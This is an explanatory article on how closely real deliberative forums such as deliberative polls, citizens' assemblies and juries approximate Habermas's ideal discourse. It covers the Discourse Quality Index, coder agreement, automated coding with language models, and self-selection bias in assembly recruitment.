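# How closely real deliberation approximates ideal deliberation

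## What is ideal deliberation, and which real forums are compared with it?

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh the reasons for and against something before they make up their minds. On several moral and political theories, a norm is valid if free, equal and informed people would agree to it after deliberating for as long as they needed. Nobody has ever held such an ideal deliberation, but governments and researchers have convened thousands of real forums in which ordinary citizens study a public question together, and social scientists have measured much of what happens in them. Any judgment of how closely these forums approximate the ideal depends partly on those measurements and partly on how closeness is defined.

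Suppose a country has to decide where to bury its nuclear waste. In the ideal discussion, everyone affected by the decision takes part. Nobody gets a better hearing for being rich or loud, nobody bluffs, all the relevant facts are available, and the discussion continues until no one has any objections left. In a real forum on the same question, two hundred people chosen by lottery arrive at a hotel on Friday evening. Only some of them have read the briefing booklet. On Saturday they talk in small groups with a moderator and question a panel of engineers and campaigners. On Sunday they fill in a questionnaire and go home.

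The imagined discussion is an ideal discourse, and the group at the hotel that weekend is a mini-public, a group of citizens who meet to learn about and discuss a public question. Organizers usually choose the members by lot (sortition), often adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

### The conditions of the ideal

Jürgen Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, names four things that people must presuppose whenever they argue in earnest: that no one with something relevant to say is excluded, that everyone has an equal chance to speak, that speakers mean what they say, and that no one is coerced. Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, developed a similar ideal for democratic politics, in which outcomes are legitimate only if equals could agree to them freely and for reasons. Spelled out in full,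 the two accounts together give seven conditions.

- Inclusion of all affected. Habermas's test of a norm is whether it could win the acceptance of everyone concerned, so a discussion among some of them falls short from the start.
- Equal voice. In a version of Habermas's rules that Kesselring (2017) reports, everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
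- Freedom from coercion. The rules exclude internal as well as external coercion, so a threat from outside the room is not the only thing that can spoil an agreement.
- Reasons rather than power. People say yes or no because of the better argument, whoever happens to make it.
- Sincerity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that, on his theory, anyone who speaks implicitly claims to be truthful as well as to be right, and a listener can challenge the speaker on either ground.
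- Full information. This is not one of Habermas's four. It comes in through his principle of universalization, under which everyone must be able to accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of a norm. People can hardly accept consequences they have never heard of.
- Unlimited time. Habermas treats argument as something that people could always carry further, because whoever claims that a statement is true takes on a duty to defend it against all future objections.

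Habermas distinguishes the agreement that ends such a discussion from a contract, which each party signs for its own advantage. *Empirische Deliberationsforschung* (Bächtiger and Wyss, 2013) describes the classical version, in which the participants even agree for identical reasons. A fair bargain between two lobbies would not count as such an agreement, even if both sides were content with it.

Both philosophers knew that this did not describe real politics. In Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen says that in both accounts "inequalities in power are stipulated away" for the sake of an idealized model.

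Later theorists loosened several of the conditions. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, distinguish a first and a second generation of ideals. Mutual respect and the absence of coercive power are unchanged between the two, but the ideal of consensus has changed a great deal. Cohen had already conceded in 1989 that even under ideal conditions people might find no reasons that persuade everybody, in which case they should vote. More recent theorists aim for consensus only where interests and values are compatible, and otherwise for a clear understanding of the conflict and a fair compromise. Curato, Dryzek and colleagues (2017), in *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research*, go further, arguing that deliberative democrats rarely wanted consensus in real decisions. They recommend "metaconsensus", in which people accept that their opponents' values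 and preferences are legitimate without coming to share them.

Many theorists have also relaxed the demand for strictly impartial argument. They now accept personal testimony, storytelling and rhetoric, partly because seminar-style reasoning comes more easily to people with long schooling. Some let participants argue from self-interest, as long as they respect fairness and other people's rights. Bächtiger and Wyss report an objection from the political theorist Elizabeth Markovits that a strict standard of sincerity is hard to apply, because people often think a proposal is both good and bad.

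The standard of equality has changed less, but the change greatly affects how to measure it. Early writers sometimes asked for equal influence. According to Bächtiger and colleagues, the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson objected that this would give a bad argument as much weight as a good one, and proposed an equal opportunity to influence instead. So if one participant changes half the minds in the room, that alone is not evidence against the forum. It also matters whether she persuaded people by the quality of her argument or the prestige of her job.

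Bächtiger and colleagues insist that the newer ideals are better thought through and make no concession to practicality. Five years earlier, Bächtiger and Wyss had called two of the same developments, the retreat from sincerity and the admission of bargaining, a realistic adaptation of the model. They added that this made empirical work much easier, since researchers could look for respectful justification and changes of opinion without examining speakers' motives. Both descriptions may be right, for different revisions. But a forum can move closer to the ideal simply because theorists have changed the ideal, and under Habermas's 1998 conditions, speakers' motives are a large part of what one would want to know about a forum.

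### Four kinds of forum

The best candidates for comparison with ideal deliberation are forums designed for deliberation and the much older trial jury. Everyday political conversation is a poor candidate. In *Deliberative Democracy and Political Decision-Making*, Green, Kingzette and Neblo review evidence that people mostly talk politics with those who already agree with them, partly because disagreement is unpleasant.

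The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues developed the deliberative poll. Organizers recruit a random sample of the population, usually pay for travel and lodging, and give participants a questionnaire about their opinions and knowledge. The participants read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, and question experts and representatives of interest groups. Then they answer the questionnaire again in private. They make no decision together, and the result is a record of their opinions before and after deliberation.

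A citizens' assembly lasts longer and ends in a vote on recommendations. British Columbia, for instance, had one decide whether to put a new electoral system to a referendum. In a consensus conference, a lay panel questions experts on a technical subject, such as biotechnology or nanotechnology, and then writes a joint report. The "citizens' jury" closely resembles a consensus conference and has nothing to do with courts. Bächtiger and colleagues put consensus conferences at 15 to 20 people, and assemblies and deliberative polls at 150 or more.

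Trial juries differ from the other forums because they decide what happened in a single case, and seldom what the rule should be. Their verdicts also take effect, whereas almost all mini-publics only advise. Juries are relevant here because their members have to agree, or nearly agree, when the decision has real consequences.

| | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly | Consensus conference | Trial jury |
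|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 150 or more, in small groups | Generally 150 or more | 15 to 20 | Commonly 12, fewer in some courts |
| Length | A day to two weeks, often a weekend | Several weekends or more | Several days, often after preparatory weekends | The trial, then talks until verdict or deadlock |
| Selection | Random sample | Lot, adjusted to resemble the population | Lot, or a mixed panel from among volunteers | Lot, after which judge or lawyers may remove people |
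| Source of information | Balanced briefing, experts, interest groups | Briefings, experts, often advocates and public submissions | Experts who answer the panel's questions | Evidence the judge admits, lawyers' arguments |
| Decision rule | None; private questionnaire | Vote on recommendations | Joint report, normally by agreement | Unanimity or a large majority |

None of the four forums in the table matches the ideal, and the one that does best on one condition tends to do worse on another. All four replace "everyone affected" with a sample, and Bächtiger and colleagues warn that a panel of 15 or 20 is often too small to represent a varied public. In a deliberative poll, nobody sees anyone else's final answers. This protects people from having to go along with the group, but it also means the poll yields a distribution of opinions rather than an agreement. A consensus conference or a jury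 produces something like Habermas's joint acceptance, but it also gives doubtful members a motive to keep quiet.

Power is harder to remove through design than the table suggests. Independent moderators and less partisan participants help, according to Curato and colleagues, but coercive power also affects who organizes a forum and which questions its members may take up. Most forums are also too short. Curato and colleagues point out that participants' opinions often shift a good deal early on and then partly shift back, so a brief event may end before their opinions settle.

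### Two meanings of "approximate"

A forum can approximate ideal discourse in its process if the right people are present, speak on equal terms, give reasons and listen to each other's. Researchers can observe much of this directly, for example by coding speeches. A forum can also approximate the ideal in its result if its members end up with roughly the views they would have held after an ideal discussion.

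Habermas argues that because people can dispute even what counts as a good reason, the procedure must explain why an outcome deserves to be presumed valid. This is only a presumption, because a courteous and balanced weekend of deliberation about nuclear waste can still go badly wrong if the briefing booklet omits a geological fault, and a bullying chairman can push a group to the same conclusion it would have reached freely.

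To talk about results with any precision one needs a target. The usual one is the full-consideration attitude, written A\*: the view a person would hold on a question with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. By definition it is the view that best fits that person's own values and interests. Let A be the view the person holds now, and put both on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour). The closeness of A to A\* is then

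1 − |A − A\*|

which equals 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they lie at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose a participant arrives at the nuclear waste weekend with a view of 0.3 on the proposed site and leaves at 0.6. If her A\* is 0.7, her closeness has risen from 0.6 to 0.9, but if her A\* is 0.1, it has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. Her answers on the two questionnaires would be the same in both cases.

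Averages add a further problem because they can hide individual errors. Suppose two participants have attitudes of 0.2 and 0.8, but on full consideration would have attitudes of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. The group's mean of 0.5 and its spread are both correct, yet each person is 0.6 away from what she would think on full consideration. A forum can therefore accurately represent considered public opinion while most of its members are mistaken about their own. That may be good enough for a government that wants to know what the public would think, but it is no use to a theory that rests on each person's own assent.

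Nobody can observe A\*, because nobody has unlimited information, and a person who has thought about something for a year might still change her mind on hearing one more argument. People asked what they would think if they knew everything can answer only from the limited knowledge they have. Political scientists have tried to simulate informed opinion statistically, by assigning poorly informed people the views of well-informed people who otherwise resemble them. This method covers only knowledge that some citizens already have, and it assumes that people who look alike in a survey would respond to that knowledge in the same way. The definition of A\* also assumes that each person has one such attitude, whatever order she hears the arguments in.

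The usual claim for a deliberative poll is more modest. Green and colleagues describe its result as an estimate of what the wider public would think if everyone took the time to learn about a proposal and hear the arguments on each side, which is far less than unlimited reflection. But they caution that the result may be a poor guide to what the public would think after a real national debate, because the organizers deliberately leave out the partisan conflict in which people normally encounter political questions.

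Even a perfect estimate of A\* would not show whether a norm passes Habermas's test, because A\* reflects one person's values and the test requires a norm that everyone could accept together. If people's values differ enough, they could all hold their full-consideration attitudes and still disagree about the waste site. An observer would then have learned that the norm fails the test, or that the issue is a matter for compromise. The first-generation theorists hoped for more convergence because they expected participants to revise their understanding of their own interests as they talked.

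Habermas's theory itself gives one reason to look for evidence about an agreement that exists only in a thought experiment. Kant supposed that a person could test a moral norm alone, by asking whether everyone could will it. Habermas replies that in a society with many ways of life, nobody can reliably imagine how a norm looks from everyone else's position, so the test needs other people who can respond. A philosopher who decides alone what ideal discourse would approve is doing roughly what Habermas says cannot be done, while real forums include at least some of those other people.

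The other reason concerns human psychology. Critics of deliberative democracy doubt that ordinary people weigh arguments as the theory requires, and they cite experiments in which people judge an argument by whether they already like its conclusion. Bächtiger and colleagues answer that an ideal can guide practice even if nobody fully attains it. Equal power, for example, remains an ideal of voting even though those who word a referendum have more power than those who vote in it. This is a fair defence of the ideal as an aim, but it gives much less support to treating an actual assembly's recommendations as if ideal discourse had approved them. Anyone who does that needs to know how far the assembly falls short of the ideal and in which direction the shortfall shifts the result.

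## How is the quality of a discussion measured?

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is the standard instrument for measuring how far a real discussion falls short of the ideal. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) derived it from Habermas's rules of argument. Coders read a transcript and rate each speech on seven features. According to *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010), Habermas approved of the index and wrote that it captures "essential features of proper deliberation".

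### The seven categories

A coder first divides the transcript into speeches, counting each turn at speaking, including an interruption, as a separate speech. The coder then looks for demands, meaning proposals about what the group should or should not decide, and rates only the passages that contain one. Clarifying questions and off-topic remarks get no score.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech short. 1: normal participation |
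| Level of justification | 0: no reason. 1: a reason with no link to the demand, or only an illustration. 2: one complete justification. 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | 0: interests of a particular group. 1: neutral. 2a: the greatest good of the greatest number. 2b: help for the least advantaged |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks. 1: no explicit remark either way. 2: at least one positive remark |
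| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them. 1: mentions but disparages them. 2: mentions them neutrally. 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position. 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another debate. 2: offers a compromise on the present question |

A complete justification explains why the proposal would lead to the result that the speaker wants. Steenbergen and colleagues tested the index on a House of Commons debate. One MP favoured taxing men and women separately because this would give abused women the courage to leave home, which scored a 2. Another MP suggested that people who did not need receipts could spend their childcare allowance on washing machines. She gave no evidence that they would, so her speech scored a 1. Speakers may leave a step unspoken only if the coder is sure that everyone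 present understood it.

A speech can receive several codes for content, since people often appeal to both a group's interests and the common good. Code 2b comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. The rules on respect are lenient. One kind remark about a group earns the top code, no matter how many insults surround it. Scoring the balance of kind and unkind remarks would be more precise, but Steenbergen and colleagues found that coders could not always do this reliably.

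### A speech coded in full

Suppose the weekend forum on nuclear waste is discussing a proposal from a participant called Tom to open the new site at once. Another participant replies:

> We shouldn't open it until the railway is finished. Otherwise the waste has to come by road through the valley, lorries skid off that road every winter, and the people living there could be exposed. They're some of the poorest families in the county, and they've been very decent about all this. Tom says the waste isn't safe where it is now, and he's right to raise that. So maybe we take the waste that can come by sea first, and the rest waits for the trains.

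Nobody interrupts her, so she gets a 1 for participation. She gets a 2 for level of justification because she makes exactly one complete argument, which connects the road to accidents and the accidents to harm. For content, she gets a 0 because she names the valley's residents and also a 2b because they are among the worst-off. She calls them decent, so she gets a 2 for respect for groups. She doesn't comment on Tom's demand, so she gets a 1 for respect for his demand, but she values his argument for it and gets a 3 for respect for counterarguments. She gets a 2 for constructive politics because she proposes a compromise that fits the question under discussion.

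To combine these numbers into an overall score, Steenbergen and colleagues first drop any category on which every speech in the debate scored the same, then sum the remaining categories that rise and fall together. In the Commons debate, this left level of justification, respect for groups, and a yes-or-no item for any appeal to the common good, with a maximum score of 6. The speech about the railway would score 5, or 8 out of 9 with counterarguments included. They left out respect for demands because it correlated negatively with everything else. Only nine speeches had codes in all the categories concerned, which is too few to show why.

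### Do coders agree?

The Commons debate on 27 February 1998 concerned government policy on women. Two of the index's inventors, Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, separately coded its 56 relevant speeches. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. This figure is slightly inflated because three of the nine judgments were the same for every speech. No speaker complained of an interruption, every speaker mentioned a group's interests, and nobody offered a compromise. On the other six judgments, the coders agreed 87% of the time.

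Two coders will also agree sometimes by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how often coders agree, corrected for chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On level of justification, Steiner and Steenbergen agreed on about 73% of the speeches, for a kappa of 0.62. On counterarguments they agreed on about 89%, but kappa was only 0.56, because counterarguments were so rare that two coders who mostly wrote "not applicable" would have agreed about three-quarters of the time by chance.

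Bächtiger and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 to 0.97 for level of justification, so trained people can apply the scheme consistently, though it may still measure the wrong thing.

### What the index found in legislatures

In a 2004 book-length study, the DQI's inventors applied it to debates in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose these countries because their institutions differ (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009, *Antecedents of deliberation*). *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005) summarizes the results. Quality was higher in consensus systems than in competitive ones, in presidential than in parliamentary systems, and in second chambers than in first chambers. It was also higher behind closed doors and on issues that did not polarize the parties. The improvement was mainly in the respect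 speakers showed.

High-quality debate typically preceded unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions. Legislators who already nearly agree find it easy to be courteous, so this pattern does not show that good discussion produced the agreement. Quality had almost no effect on how egalitarian the decisions were, which is evidence against the view that better discussion produces fairer policy.

Scores on the different categories also did not rise and fall together. *Deliberation in parliaments*, a critical review of this research, notes that only the three respect categories behaved consistently. Legislators often treated their opponents' arguments with great respect but refused to compromise. In *Conclusion and research outlook* (2009), Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues accept that discourse quality is a cluster of separate elements, and say they often had to analyse these one at a time. Not all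 the results carry over to other parliaments either. *The politics of justification?* (2011) reports that the type of issue affected debate in the European Parliament, but not in the expected direction.

### Does a high score mean good deliberation?

The index's inventors defend its validity mainly by arguing that scores varied with institutions and issues in ways that deliberative theory can explain. They do not claim that this is conclusive, and some of the variation has another possible explanation. Second chambers often have strong norms of civility, as Bächtiger and colleagues note in their 2010 article, so a higher respect score there could reflect either better deliberation or members simply following those norms.

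Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of the index because coders would have to guess at speakers' true preferences. If the woman who wants to wait for the railway secretly owns shares in the railway company, she still scores 8 out of 9. *Deliberation in parliaments* treats this as a fundamental defect, since legislators can score highly by presenting a partisan strategy as concern for the common good. The political theorist Dennis Thompson replies that only the arguments matter, not the motives behind them. Habermas makes a related point about courts, whose procedures make arguments count whatever the parties intend. These replies work well enough for judging whether a forum gave the arguments a proper hearing, but less well for judging whether everyone really accepted the conclusion, as ideal discourse requires.

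The index also doesn't measure whether a speaker is right. Coders check that the speaker offers evidence and connects it to a conclusion, but they don't judge whether the evidence is good. The speech would score the same if no lorry had ever skidded off the valley road, and adding a second complete but weak reason would raise its justification code from 2 to 3. Bächtiger and colleagues concede that a clever speaker can use elaborate arguments to hide a weak case. People may also lose points for leaving out steps that seem obvious to them.

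Coders judge only the form of the reasons because, on Habermas's theory, only the participants can decide what counts as a good reason. An outside coder has no authority to overrule them. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. If a speaker gives no reason for a demand, the other participants have nothing to assess, but giving two reasons doesn't rule out that the demand is foolish.

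Even respect can be hard to recognize in a transcript, because a coder who misses sarcasm may record it as respect. In the Commons debate, for example, a Labour MP courteously agreed with a Conservative that quotas lower standards, and added that men had benefited from quotas for centuries.

Total scores can also hide differences between debates. A debate with moderate respect and moderate willingness to compromise can get the same total as one in which everybody is respectful but nobody will compromise. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) instead propose a "lexical scale", which orders the criteria so that meeting a later one counts only if the discussion has met the earlier ones. But someone must choose the order, and theorists disagree about which features of deliberation matter most. Other revisions have changed the categories, for example by adding an "in-depth" level of justification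 and counting stories as reasons.

Scoring speeches one by one may also miss the quality of the discussion. Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues observe in *What is a Good Conversation?* that theorists regard quality as a property of the whole exchange. For example, ten excellent speeches on ten different points would make a poor discussion. The participation category suits members of parliament, who can nearly always speak, but Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture people who never got into the discussion.

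### How good is good enough?

The political theorist John Dryzek made a different objection in 2007. Even if the DQI ranks discussions correctly, he wrote, it is "just a comparative measure", and no theory specifies the score at which deliberation becomes good enough.

Bächtiger and Lindell, in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*, respond by using the best real case they could find as a yardstick, a Swiss parliamentary debate from the 1990s on a new constitutional article about languages. Conditions were close to the best that politics offers. A committee met in private, there was little polarization, and participants wanted a solution that all the language groups could accept. Independent coders had already identified four sessions as close to the deliberative ideal. Bächtiger and Lindell compared these with the parliamentary debates from the 2004 study and with Europolis,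 a deliberative poll on migration that brought citizens from across the European Union to Brussels in 2009.

| Share of speeches with | Four best Swiss sessions (100 speeches) | Parliaments in four countries (4,805) | Europolis (943) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated or in-depth justification | 68% | 39% | 10% |
| Appeal to the common good | 31% | 15% | 16% |
| Explicit respect | 39% | 12% | 16% |
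| Disrespect | 7% | 24% | 4% |

The citizens at Europolis justified their views less fully than politicians but were much less disrespectful. They gave no reason or an incomplete one in 58% of their speeches, and working-class participants scored lower than others. The citizens' small lead in explicit respect is uncertain, because the published respect figures for parliaments add up to 107%, so at least one must be wrong. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap in disrespect.

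This answers part of Dryzek's objection. Independent coders chose the four sessions, so the figures show roughly how a discussion scores on the DQI when observers already consider it good. But they cover only one committee in one country, discussing an unusually cooperative issue, and even the best discussion coded so far could fall well short of good enough. Bächtiger and Lindell also doubt that a single standard should apply everywhere, because citizens lack politicians' time and resources, and because public parliamentary debates are partly meant to set out opposing cases at length. That seems reasonable, but if each kind of forum has its own standard, we can't use the scores to tell which kind comes closest to the ideal.

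### Asking the participants

Participants can report things that no transcript contains, such as whether they felt respected. The largest body of comparable ratings comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which 20 to 24 citizens spend about four or five days studying a ballot measure and then write a statement for other voters. Researchers surveyed 318 panelists in fifteen Reviews held in Oregon and four other American states between 2010 and 2018. On average, the panelists rated analytic rigour (whether the Review had weighed the arguments and values on both sides) 4.21 out of 5 and democratic quality (respect, consideration and the chance to speak) 4.41.

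Panelists who gave higher ratings were more satisfied. Each extra point for rigour was associated with about half a point more satisfaction and a third of a point more confidence that they had learned enough to decide. The ratings did not predict how much panelists said their opinions had changed, and the statistical model explained only about 1% of the variation in opinion change.

The link with satisfaction is weak evidence that the panelists perceived real quality, since a satisfied person may give everything on the form a high rating. Panelists in five-day Reviews also did not rate the analysis as significantly more rigorous than panelists in shorter ones did, although they reported more learning and more opinion change, which might lead one to expect higher ratings.

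People judge a forum by what they are used to. In one forum, participants of colour gave higher ratings than white participants, apparently because they were comparing it with places where people seldom listened to them. Participants also can't lower their ratings because a discussion left out a fact they have never heard of.

### Coding by machine

Hand coding is slow and expensive. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* notes that most empirical studies therefore cover only a few thousand speeches. Researchers have tried to remove this limit by automating the coding.

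Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a software company developed DeliBERT, which extracts claims and premises from a transcript and sorts them into arguments for and against each proposal. On transcripts from a deliberative poll about electoral reform, it achieved an F1 score of 0.76, against 0.79 for human coders. F1 combines precision P, the share of the program's finds that are correct, with recall R, the share of the true cases that it finds:

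F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a transcript contains 100 arguments and a program marks 90 passages, 72 of them correctly. Precision is then 0.80, recall is 0.72, and F1 is 0.76.

DeliBERT thus finds arguments almost as well as people do, but finding arguments is a smaller task than grading them. In a 2021 deliberative poll of 664 young Americans, the number of arguments DeliBERT found for each participant correlated at about 0.95 with the number of seconds that participant spoke, so ranking participants by speaking time would have given nearly the same order.

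Researchers have also tried grading discussions with large language models. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, a model and eight people rated contributions for justification, novelty and two other qualities. The model came closer to the average human rating than a single annotator did, but groups of three annotators came closer than the model on all four qualities. The Delft research on scaling tested four models together on three DQI categories. Their agreement with human coders was within 0.05 of the humans' agreement with each other, but for counterarguments the researchers would trust the models only alongside a human coder. They attributed the difficulty with counterarguments more to the wording of the coding instructions than to the models.

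A larger test in October 2026 was less encouraging for the original index. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, had six language models apply it to 100 committee transcripts from the Israeli parliament. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The models reached 0.40 overall and only 0.08 on level of justification. Agreement may have been low partly because the models rated segments of up to 1,500 words, while the median turn was ten words long. A single code for justification then has to cover dozens of turns by different people.

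Agreement was higher, at 0.57 to 0.58, for coding schemes that a language model had drawn up from the transcripts. But these schemes left out level of justification and included matters that are easier to agree on, such as procedural decorum, so some of the gain in reliability may have come from measuring something less like Habermas's ideal. All these figures describe agreement among models, which could share the same mistakes.

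Automation is probably most useful where it connects what people said with what happened next. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) used a language model to label each statement in a deliberative poll by its stance and how well it was justified, then linked each room's transcript to the participants' answers before and after the discussion. *From Dialogue to Decision*, an MIT thesis, uses language models to trace how suggestions in a student assembly turned into recommendations. Such work can test whether well-justified statements have more effect than poorly justified ones, which a quality score alone cannot establish.

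*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tests what such scores leave out. Groups of five language models discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies, and *AQuA* (2024), an automated scoring method related to the DQI, rated the transcripts. The models averaged 2.94 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for citizens at Europolis. But their gain on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share considerations also share preferences, was only about 30% of the gain in human assemblies. The models' views were about a third as diverse as the human groups' at the start, and the models seldom defended incompatible positions. They scored about as well as humans because they gave reasons, acknowledged one another and stayed polite, even though they disagreed very little.

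## Who takes part in citizens' assemblies, and what comes of them?

Organizers of a citizens' assembly begin with a lottery that gives every household or resident on a list the same chance of being invited. Most recipients decline, so the members are drawn only from people willing to take part.

Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, chose its members in the usual way. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that the organizers wrote to 30,000 random households with about 60,000 eligible people. Of these people, 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered and gave details such as their age, education and region. The organizers then used stratified selection to draw 110 members from the volunteers, with quotas to keep each group close to its share of the population.

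Even the lottery leaves people out, because electoral registers and similar lists can omit immigrants and homeless people (Spada and Peixoto, 2025, *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*). According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, 14,000 households received an invitation to nominate one adult for an assembly in Dublin, so whoever opened the letter had some say in who applied.

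An acceptance rate of 2.9% is ordinary. Spada and Peixoto found a median of 4% among 343 forums in a database kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and 90% of the forums had rates below 11%. The four oldest rates in the table below come from Jacquet's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), the Austrian rate from Haselmayer's *Participation in the Good Council* (2025), and the German rate from Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*.

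| Forum | Share who volunteered |
|---|---|
| British Columbia, electoral reform, 2004 | 7.4% |
| Netherlands, electoral reform, 2006 | 6.2% |
| Ontario, electoral reform, 2006–2007 | 5.7% |
| Belgium, G1000, 2011 | 3.0% |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 2.9% |
| Austria, Good Council, 2024 | 14.2% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, artificial intelligence, 2026 | 7.5% |

Organizers calculate acceptance rates in different ways. Climate Assembly UK's rate would be nearly twice as high if it were calculated per household instead of per person. Before a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, 2,742 of the 5,000 people contacted were interested in principle, but only 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the acceptance rate was 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

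Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people volunteered for Climate Assembly UK at higher rates than others. Quotas can correct each of these imbalances separately but may miss combinations. An assembly can have the right number of women and the right number of young people, yet hardly any young women. Flanigan and colleagues therefore propose to weight each volunteer by q, the probability that someone like her volunteers at all:

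chance of selection = k × (1/q) / (sum of 1/q over all volunteers)

If members of one group are half as likely to volunteer as members of another, each of its volunteers gets twice the chance of a seat. In a simulation, this gave everyone nearly the same overall chance of membership, whereas the method then in use left some people with less than half of a fair chance. But organizers can estimate how likely people are to volunteer only from traits they have asked about.

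### A group that matches the census but not the public

Suppose the government invites 10,000 people to volunteer for 100 seats in an assembly on the nuclear waste site. Graduates make up 40% of the population. Half of graduates and a quarter of everyone else are interested in politics, so 35% of the population is. Among those invited, 8% of the interested people volunteer, but only 1% of the rest do. The organizers reserve 40 seats for graduates and draw at random from the volunteers in each group.

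| | Invited | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, interested | 2,000 | 160 | 36 |
| Graduates, not interested | 2,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Non-graduates, interested | 1,500 | 120 | 44 |
| Non-graduates, not interested | 4,500 | 45 | 16 |
| Total | 10,000 | 345 | 100 |

The quota fully corrects for education, reducing graduates from 52% of the volunteers to 40% of the members. But people interested in politics make up 81% of the volunteers and still hold 80 of the 100 seats. If 60% of interested people and 40% of the others favour the site, then 47% of the population is in favour, compared with 56% of the assembly. The assembly therefore has a majority in favour before deliberation begins, while the population does not. Inviting 20,000 people would double the number of volunteers in every group but leave the percentages unchanged.

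Organizers can add a quota for opinions if enough people of each opinion volunteer. Climate Assembly UK asked its 1,715 volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. Only four were "not at all concerned", although that group's share of the population entitled it to six or seven seats. At the same rate, the organizers would have had to send about 52,500 letters instead of 30,000 to find seven. Even those seven might not have been typical of unconcerned people, because they would have been willing to spend several weekends discussing the climate.

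Small assemblies can also differ from the population by chance. The median forum in the OECD database has 40 participants. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60% of the population favours a policy, a random sample of 40 could easily contain from 45% to 75% in favour.

Members also drop out, and their replacements can upset the balance again. Involve's *Representative*, a guide for organizers, suggests that recruiting people in person may help to keep them, but warns that it relies on the recruiters' integrity. In 2018, it emerged that a recruiter for the Irish Citizens' Assembly had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. The seven had attended only one weekend, which was not about abortion.

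### Who declines, and who would come?

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had declined to join one of three Belgian forums. Some had scheduling conflicts or preferred to concentrate on family and work. Others thought they knew too little to contribute, or disliked public meetings. Others had given up on politics or expected politicians to ignore the result. Scheduling conflicts probably have little to do with people's views on nuclear waste, but distrust of politicians may be closely related to them, so an assembly without distrustful people could easily reach a different conclusion.

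For one of the three forums, in the small municipality of Grez-Doiceau, organizers telephoned 115 randomly chosen numbers. Three of the people they reached turned up. The other 44 participants were volunteers who came through friends, family or advertisements.

Many people who refuse one invitation might accept another. *Who Wants To Deliberate* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2006 survey of Americans in which 83% of respondents were at least somewhat interested in attending a session where citizens would discuss public issues. Younger people, ethnic minorities and people with lower incomes were more interested than others, which reverses the usual pattern in party politics. The researchers randomly varied the details of the session they described. Interest rose if participants would receive $25 or meet their member of Congress, but whether the session lasted an hour or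 a day made no detectable difference.

Agreeing to a hypothetical day requires no commitment, so Neblo and colleagues also invited respondents to a real event, an hour's online discussion of immigration with their own member of Congress. Of those invited, 65% agreed in principle. Of those the researchers then assigned to a session, 34% showed up, which implies that about 22% of the people asked would attend. That is far below the 83% for the hypothetical day, but far above the usual 4% for an assembly that takes up several weekends.

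Neblo and colleagues conclude that people stay away mainly because they dislike politics as it is now. In a separate survey, 62% of respondents were more interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests lost influence, while 8% showed the opposite pattern. Similarly, Pilet et al. (2023) found that support for citizens' assemblies in fifteen Western European countries was highest among people with less education, a low sense of political competence and anti-elite feelings. Support also depended partly on whether respondents expected an outcome they would like. But some of the people Jacquet asked said they stayed away because they doubted their own competence or felt alienated from politics, so approving of assemblies is evidently not enough to make people attend.

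Payment can bring in more volunteers without making them more typical of the population. In 2024, the 50 residents on Austria's Good Council decided how to give away €25 million belonging to Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who campaigns for wealth taxes. Members received €1,200 a weekend, compared with €100 at the government's climate council, and the acceptance rate was more than twice as high. But graduates' share of the volunteers was 2.3 times their share of the population, while the ratio for people with only compulsory schooling was 0.4.

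The gain from payment was in the number of volunteers. Haselmayer reports that 126 people with only compulsory schooling volunteered for the 12 seats reserved for them, so the organizers could fill every quota. Money mattered most to volunteers who were unemployed or less interested in politics, which suggests that it brought in some people who would otherwise have stayed away. Only two of the 50 members needed replacing. Payment may not fully explain these results, because the project was in the news worldwide and, unlike most assemblies, had a fortune to give away.

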